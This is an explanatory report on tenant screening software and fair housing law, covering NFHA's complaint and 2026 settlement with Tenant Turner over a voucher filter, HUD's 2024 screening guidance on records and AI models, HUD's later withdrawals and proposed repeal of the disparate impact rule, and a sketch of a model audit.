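Many states and cities have source-of-income laws, which bar landlords from refusing tenants because of how they pay. But NFHA and two Pennsylvania groups, the Fair Housing Rights Center and the Housing Equality Center, brought their complaint under the federal Fair Housing Act, which does not mention vouchers. They therefore argued that excluding voucher holders has a disparate impact on Black renters. They also alleged that the notices were discriminatory statements. That claim looks weaker because the notices never mentioned race, but the groups pointed out that people often use "Section 8", an older name for the voucher program, as a proxy for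 Black households.

The groups filed an administrative complaint with HUD on May 14, 2024, which Rice signed for NFHA, though she told the House committee that NFHA had filed a lawsuit. Filing with HUD may have helped them, because they described their injury as diverted resources and a frustrated mission. The Second Circuit later rejected that theory when it dismissed the Connecticut Fair Housing Center's claim, but that limit applies to lawsuits in federal court, not to complaints to HUD.

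Tenant Turner had already settled a similar lawsuit, brought by the Massachusetts attorney general, in April 2022. It agreed not to offer features in that state that disqualified voucher holders. NFHA alleged that the company kept the filter running in cities and counties elsewhere with similar protections for voucher holders. If so, the company knew about the problem. The settlement also suggests that the software could work without the filter, which would help NFHA show that a less discriminatory practice was available.

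### The tests and the listings

In 2019, NFHA began with a fair housing test, a controlled test in which people pose as applicants to see how they are treated. It sent two requests to view the same home in Washington, D.C., one from a person with a voucher and one from a person without. The voucher holder got a screen that began "Sorry" and listed the restrictions. The software passed the other request to the property manager.

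From late 2021 to 2024, the three groups had testers make more than 50 further attempts to book viewings in Philadelphia, Memphis and other cities. In 45 of these attempts, a tester with a voucher could not book a viewing. The "Sorry" screen appeared in 44 of them, and in the other the tester learned that no viewings were available. In Charlotte, North Carolina, a tester without a voucher tried the same home on the same day as a tester with a voucher and received an email to schedule a visit.

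The groups deliberately chose homes whose listings already excluded vouchers, so the 45 results show that the software enforced the restriction consistently, but they don't estimate how often voucher holders are refused across the site. Most attempts had no matching tester without a voucher, but a comparison was less necessary because the screen usually listed the voucher as a reason for the refusal. By September 2023, two testers in Philadelphia saw a vaguer message that they could not "automatically schedule" a showing because of the property's requirements.

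NFHA also analyzed all the listings on the site in five separate months between August 2022 and March 2023 and counted 4,005 that excluded voucher holders. A home that stayed on the market for several months may appear more than once in that total. On one day in summer 2022, the site had more than 440 listings that excluded voucher holders.

NFHA's documents give different counts of the places where the listings appeared. The complaint names 54 places with source-of-income protections where restrictive listings appeared. The press release, National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA and Fellow Fair Housing Advocates File Complaint Against National Tenant Screening* (2024), puts the 4,005 listings in 23 such places. The named list is better evidence for the number of places. However, the complaint does not clearly say that all 4,005 listings were in those places, so the total is not a reliable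 count of local-law violations.

### The Memphis figures

To show a disparate impact, the groups needed to compare how the filter affected Black and White renters. For Memphis, the complaint gives a "disparity ratio" of 96 (7,233 Black voucher households divided by 75 White ones), meaning that the filter could exclude 96 Black households for every White household.

The ratio does not measure how much more likely a Black renter is to be excluded than a White renter, because Memphis has more Black renters. Of its 147,692 renter households, 68.8 percent are Black and 20.6 percent are White. Each group's exclusion rate can be calculated from those figures.

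| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Renter households | about 101,600 | about 30,400 |
| Households with a voucher | 7,233 | 75 |
| Share with a voucher | 7.1% | 0.25% |

A Black renter household in Memphis is therefore about 29 times as likely as a White one to have a voucher. This number is more useful for a disparate impact claim, which depends on rates of exclusion. The complaint's figure of 96 is larger because it is 29 multiplied by the ratio of Black to White renter households, about 3.3.

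The ratio of 29 is itself approximate. The 75 White households appear to be 1 percent of the city's 7,534 voucher households. If NFHA rounded that percentage to the nearest whole number, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 19 to 57. Even 19 would be a large disparity. A company defending the filter would probably point out that it would not affect the 93 percent of Black renter households without a voucher.

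For Philadelphia, the complaint does compare the shares of renters who have vouchers, which are about 13 percent for Black renters and 1.7 percent for White renters. It describes Black households as almost nine times as likely to be affected, although these rates give a ratio of about 7.6. Its national figures imply a ratio of about four, so Memphis is an extreme case.

### The 2026 settlement

The groups and Tenant Turner announced a settlement on July 1, 2026. Without admitting liability, the company agreed to pay the groups $85,000, adopt an equal opportunity policy, train its staff and require new advertisers to certify that they follow fair housing laws. It had already removed the features that could identify or filter out voucher holders when they tried to book a viewing, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement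 to Strengthen Fair Housing* (2026).

Tenant Turner's chief executive, Vanessa Anderson, said the company did not believe that its platform "was used to discriminate against voucher holders". The company also said people could still contact landlords directly to arrange a viewing. That might have helped it argue that the software had made booking harder without denying anyone a home. The argument is less convincing for listings that told voucher holders the property was not available to them, since few people would call after reading that.

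Rice praised the company's cooperation and its commitment to training. Removing the filter probably helped renters more than the payment did, because it affects every voucher holder who uses the site. Landlords can still refuse vouchers in other ways. When the groups filed the complaint in 2024, the Housing Equality Center said that Philadelphia rental providers had refused vouchers in 68 percent of its tests over the previous three years.

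## HUD's 2024 screening guidance and what followed

NFHA had pressed HUD for several years to deal with screening software. It objected to a 2020 HUD rule that it feared would protect predictive screening tools from disparate impact claims, and in 2021 it joined a memo urging the Biden administration to address discrimination caused by housing technology. The 2020 rule never took effect because a federal court in Massachusetts blocked it that October. In March 2023, HUD reinstated its 2013 rule, which contains the three-step test.

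A year later, on April 29, HUD (2024) published the guidance that Rice praised to Congress, along with companion guidance on housing advertisements. The screening guidance covers landlords and screening companies, and every kind of screening from manual checks to machine learning. It is not binding, but it showed both groups how HUD interpreted the Fair Housing Act.

### Who is responsible

HUD told landlords that they remain responsible for their rental decisions even if a company does most of the screening. A landlord can also be liable for discrimination by a company that acts as its agent, whether or not the landlord knew about it. HUD advised landlords to compare each negative report with their own published policy, and to accept an applicant who meets the policy even if the software recommends denial. By contrast, the management company in Mary Louis's case told her it could not override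 her SafeRent score.

HUD's position on screening companies was more open to dispute. It said a company can be liable for facilitating a discriminatory decision that the landlord formally makes, even if the company's report does not recommend a denial. HUD said a score is often enough, particularly if the company helped choose the criteria or their weights. It relied on the 2023 SafeRent ruling and an early ruling in the CrimSAFE case, and acknowledged in a footnote that the CrimSAFE trial had ended in the company's favor. The Second Circuit has since required proof that the company directly caused the denial, so facilitating one may not be enough in that circuit.

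The CrimSAFE rulings gave screening companies a reason to let landlords choose the settings. HUD also wanted landlords to choose, because it thought a screening company should carry out a landlord's policy rather than set one. But it advised companies not to offer options likely to cause fair housing problems, such as unlimited lookback periods for criminal records, and to make any default the least exclusionary option. CrimSAFE's grid, which allowed lookback periods of up to 99 years for convictions, would conflict with that advice.

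### Records, reasons and disputes

HUD's advice on records would have helped the tenant in the earlier hypothetical, who lost 20 points for an eviction case that a judge had dismissed. HUD said that an eviction case is irrelevant if the tenant won, and that landlords and screening companies should disregard a record with an unclear outcome until they find out how the case ended. Even simple models that use eviction records should distinguish between outcomes.

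On accuracy, HUD said that a record should match an applicant on several pieces of identifying information, never on a name alone. It also pointed out that the same error rate can harm one group more than another. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 percent of records are wrong in every group, and that 300 of 1,000 Black applicants have a record but only 100 of 1,000 White applicants do. The errors then affect 15 Black applicants and five White applicants.

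HUD asked landlords to publish their criteria in enough detail for applicants to judge their chances before paying a fee. It said a denial letter should list every reason and attach the records behind the decision. If the reason is a credit score, the letter should give the required score, the applicant's score and its source. This would meet part of Rice's objection to secrecy, but a renter who learns that she scored 52 and needed 60 still does not know how the model calculated her score. HUD encouraged companies to disclose how they set criteria and weights, but did not say the Act requires it.

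HUD said applicants should also be able to dispute whether an accurate record is relevant, for example an eviction that resulted from domestic violence. It wanted companies to keep corrections in later screenings, because the CFPB had heard from renters whose errors reappeared after being corrected. It said the dispute process should be quick enough that landlords don't have to hold an apartment open indefinitely, but it set no deadline.

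### Credit, evictions and criminal records

HUD wrote that it was "unaware of any studies" showing that credit scores accurately predict a successful tenancy. This claim is easier to defend than Rice's statement to the House committee that there is "no evidence", because it covers only credit and only the studies HUD knew of. HUD also exempted any alternative score that a company designs for renting and proves to be predictive, so a company with good validation data could keep scoring applicants.

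HUD cited racial gaps in credit scores much like those in the SafeRent case. It suggested that landlords skip the credit check for applicants with housing vouchers, because the housing agency has already judged that the tenant can afford the rent and will raise the subsidy if the tenant's income falls. That weakens the case for checking credit, although the subsidy adjustment does not help a tenant whose income is steady but debts are growing.

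Black renters are also overrepresented in eviction records. They make up less than a fifth of renters but face more than half of all eviction filings. HUD advised against denying anyone over a case that the tenant won, the landlord dropped or the two sides settled. The advice on settlements is the hardest to justify, because a tenant who owes three months' rent may settle by agreeing to repay it, and a later landlord could reasonably want to know that.

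HUD mostly repeated its earlier guidance on criminal records. Its advice on arrests, old convictions and rehabilitation was close to what NFHA had proposed to the housing finance agency in 2023. HUD took its example of an overbroad policy from a case it had brought against a landlord who evicted a tenant in good standing over a 15-year-old forgery conviction.

### What HUD asked of AI models

HUD described a model trained on data about past tenants to find which variables correlate with eviction. Removing race from the data does not make such a model neutral, because the model can give more weight to other factors that together stand in for race. HUD therefore advised companies to check the model's results as well as its inputs. The training data should represent each demographic group among both "good" and "bad" tenants, and companies should keep testing the model as the population changes.

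HUD also preferred models that people can interpret, provided they lose little accuracy or fairness. A company with an opaque model takes a legal risk because, if the model has a discriminatory effect, the company may be unable to prove that the criteria behind a denial were necessary.

HUD recommended that a model have comparable predictiveness and error rates across groups. This is difficult to carry out because the two aims conflict if the groups miss rent at different rates.

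| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would miss rent | 100 | 200 |
| Would miss rent, and the model declines them | 50 | 100 |
| Would pay, but the model declines them | 50 | 100 |
| Share of reliable payers declined | 5.6% (50 of 900) | 12.5% (100 of 800) |

In each group, the model declines half of the people who would miss rent, and half of the people it declines would have missed rent. It is equally predictive for both groups by these two measures, but it turns away reliable payers in Group B at more than twice the rate in Group A. A company could equalize those rates only by making the model less predictive for one group or more predictive for the other. HUD did not say which measure should take priority, or how much accuracy a company must give up to reduce the disparity.

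### Rice's requests to Congress

The guidance was less than three months old when Rice described it to the House committee. She said it set out what information an AI model should consider, and that applicants should get clear reasons for a denial and a chance to correct their records. She did not mention its advice on testing models, although testing was central to her own requests.

Many of those requests concerned lenders. Financial regulators had asked for comments on AI in March 2021, and NFHA and its allies replied that July. Rice complained that three years later the regulators had still issued no guidance. She wanted them to say which methods of testing for discrimination they would accept, and to act against institutions with weak controls. This approach is harder to apply to rental housing because regulators routinely supervise banks, while HUD learns about discrimination largely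 from complaints. HUD can also open an investigation itself.

The legislation Rice proposed would also cover screening companies, which would have to search for alternatives and replace a discriminatory system with a fairer one. Notices of automated decisions would have to explain how people could improve their outcomes. This requirement would help a renter who can pay off a debt more than one whose score depends on an old eviction filing. Rice also asked for more funding for oversight and for training federal staff to test AI systems.

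### The guidance's present status

HUD has withdrawn much of its fair housing guidance since 2025, but its two main lists of discarded documents do not include the screening guidance. HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026), published on April 6, lists eight documents that ceased to apply on September 17, 2025. In *Fair Housing Guidance Memoranda and Documents*, HUD's general counsel, David Woll, lists 12 more documents, and part of a 13th, that no longer express his office's opinion or policy.

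| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| Criminal-records guidance, April 2016 | On the general counsel's list |
| Memo implementing that guidance, June 2022 | On the withdrawal notice |
| Advertising guidance, April 2024 | On the withdrawal notice |
| Screening guidance, April 2024 | On neither list |
| Legal memo on source-of-income restrictions, November 2024 | On the general counsel's list |

The screening guidance therefore appears to remain formally in place, but its omission is weak evidence that HUD still supports it. HUD said in the April notice that its review was continuing. Its policy is to keep only guidance that a statute prescribes, that is consistent with the law and that reduces compliance burdens. The screening guidance, which recommends a long list of practices to landlords, would probably fail that test. It also cites criminal-records documents that HUD has since dropped and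 CFPB opinions that the bureau withdrew in 2025.

HUD also made a separate change to its policy on criminal records. According to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, HUD Secretary Scott Turner sent public housing authorities and owners a letter on November 25, 2025, giving them broad discretion to screen for criminal activity that would affect health, safety or other residents' peaceful enjoyment of the property.

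The National Fair Housing Alliance and its allies described that change as the rescission of "guidance applying the disparate-impact doctrine to tenant screening practices". But the document they cited in *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026) was the 2016 criminal-records guidance. They listed the 2024 screening guidance separately and did not say that HUD had rescinded it.

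### The proposal to repeal the disparate impact rule

HUD's proposal of January 14, 2026 would delete the three-step test from the agency's regulations, which would have a broader effect than withdrawing any single document. HUD (2026) cited an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. According to the order, such liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" whenever outcomes differ. HUD added that case law keeps developing and that, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

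The claim about a presumption is the weakest of these reasons, because the first step of HUD's test puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff. The point about deference is correct, but it does not require repeal. The National Fair Housing Alliance replied that courts may still find an agency's reading persuasive. It also noted that HUD was keeping its many other regulations interpreting the Act, though the same reasoning would apply to them.

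HUD said repeal would affect no one's rights and leave the matter to the courts. NFHA argued that the real purpose was to stop HUD itself from handling these claims, because the agency's investigators and administrative judges rely on the regulation. HUD had already told its staff in September 2025 to prioritize intentional discrimination. Its new funding terms bar state and local agencies from issuing disparate impact findings and private fair housing groups from using HUD grants to bring such claims. NFHA also cited a *New York Times* report from that month that HUD had issued four charges of discrimination in 2025, compared with an average of 35 in earlier years.

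HUD would probably not act on a complaint like the one against Tenant Turner now, and the Second Circuit's CrimSAFE ruling would make it hard for fair housing groups to sue in federal court in that circuit instead.

NFHA's comment also called disparate impact "frequently the only viable mechanism" for finding and remedying discrimination by automated systems, because intent is hard to prove when a company treats its model as a trade secret. Its best example was Loan Prospector, the software that Freddie Mac uses to evaluate mortgage applications. Between 1995 and 2000, under pressure from regulators, Freddie Mac revised its methods, and the share of Black borrowers the software approved rose from 23 to 54 percent. The software also became better at predicting risk.

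This is good evidence that a company can make a model both fairer and more accurate, although other changes in the mortgage market may account for some of the increase. The comment gives no comparable result for tenant screening.

HUD accepted comments until February 13, 2026, and does not appear to have issued a final rule. On September 17, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) still described the administration as moving to eliminate a 50-year-old civil rights standard. Its statement, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026), welcomed new guidance from 14 state attorneys general, who said that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing and other areas and that they would continue to enforce them.

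Even a final repeal would leave the Fair Housing Act and the Supreme Court's *Inclusive Communities* decision in place. HUD acknowledges in its withdrawal notice that people can sue in federal or state court within two years of a discriminatory act. State fair housing and source-of-income laws also remain, and states can enforce them, as Massachusetts did against Tenant Turner. But a renter who sues without HUD's help has to find a lawyer and obtain the statistical evidence, which is expensive when the company keeps its model secret.

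### Auditing a screening model

NFHA subtitled the AI chapter of its October 2026 trends report "The Year of Institutional Adoption and Deregulation". With less federal enforcement, NFHA's proposals for fairness audits and transparency standards matter more, because they are meant to catch discrimination before a renter has to prove it in court. In 2024 Rice asked Congress to ensure that companies use tools such as NFHA's own 2022 audit framework, *Purpose, Process, and Monitoring*.

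The title names the stages of the audit. An audit of a tenant screening model that followed them, and checked for the problems that Rice and HUD identified, could run like this:

1. **Purpose.** The auditor establishes what the model predicts and why the landlord needs to know it. "Will miss a rent payment" is a more precise target than "will be a bad tenant". An eviction filing is a poor substitute for either. The auditor also asks whether a simpler check, such as comparing income with rent, would do the job.
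2. **Process.** The auditor traces where the records come from, how the company matches them to people and which variables the model uses. The next task is to test alternatives. For the model in the hypothetical case, the auditor could remove dismissed eviction filings and rerun the model on past tenants. If it still predicts missed rent as well and declines fewer Black applicants, the company should adopt the new version.
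3. **Monitoring.** After the landlord starts using the model, the auditor compares denials, errors and successful disputes across groups. A new data vendor can change the results even if nobody touches the model, so one test before launch is not enough.

The second-stage test cannot cover rejected applicants, because nobody knows how they would have paid. Private landlords rarely record an applicant's race, so the auditor may have to estimate it from names and addresses. Both problems make the results less certain, but an auditor could still detect a large disparity or a variable that adds nothing to the prediction.

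An auditor also needs access to the model and its data, and a company can refuse that access if the audit is voluntary. SafeRent's settlement requires outside validation, but it binds only SafeRent.
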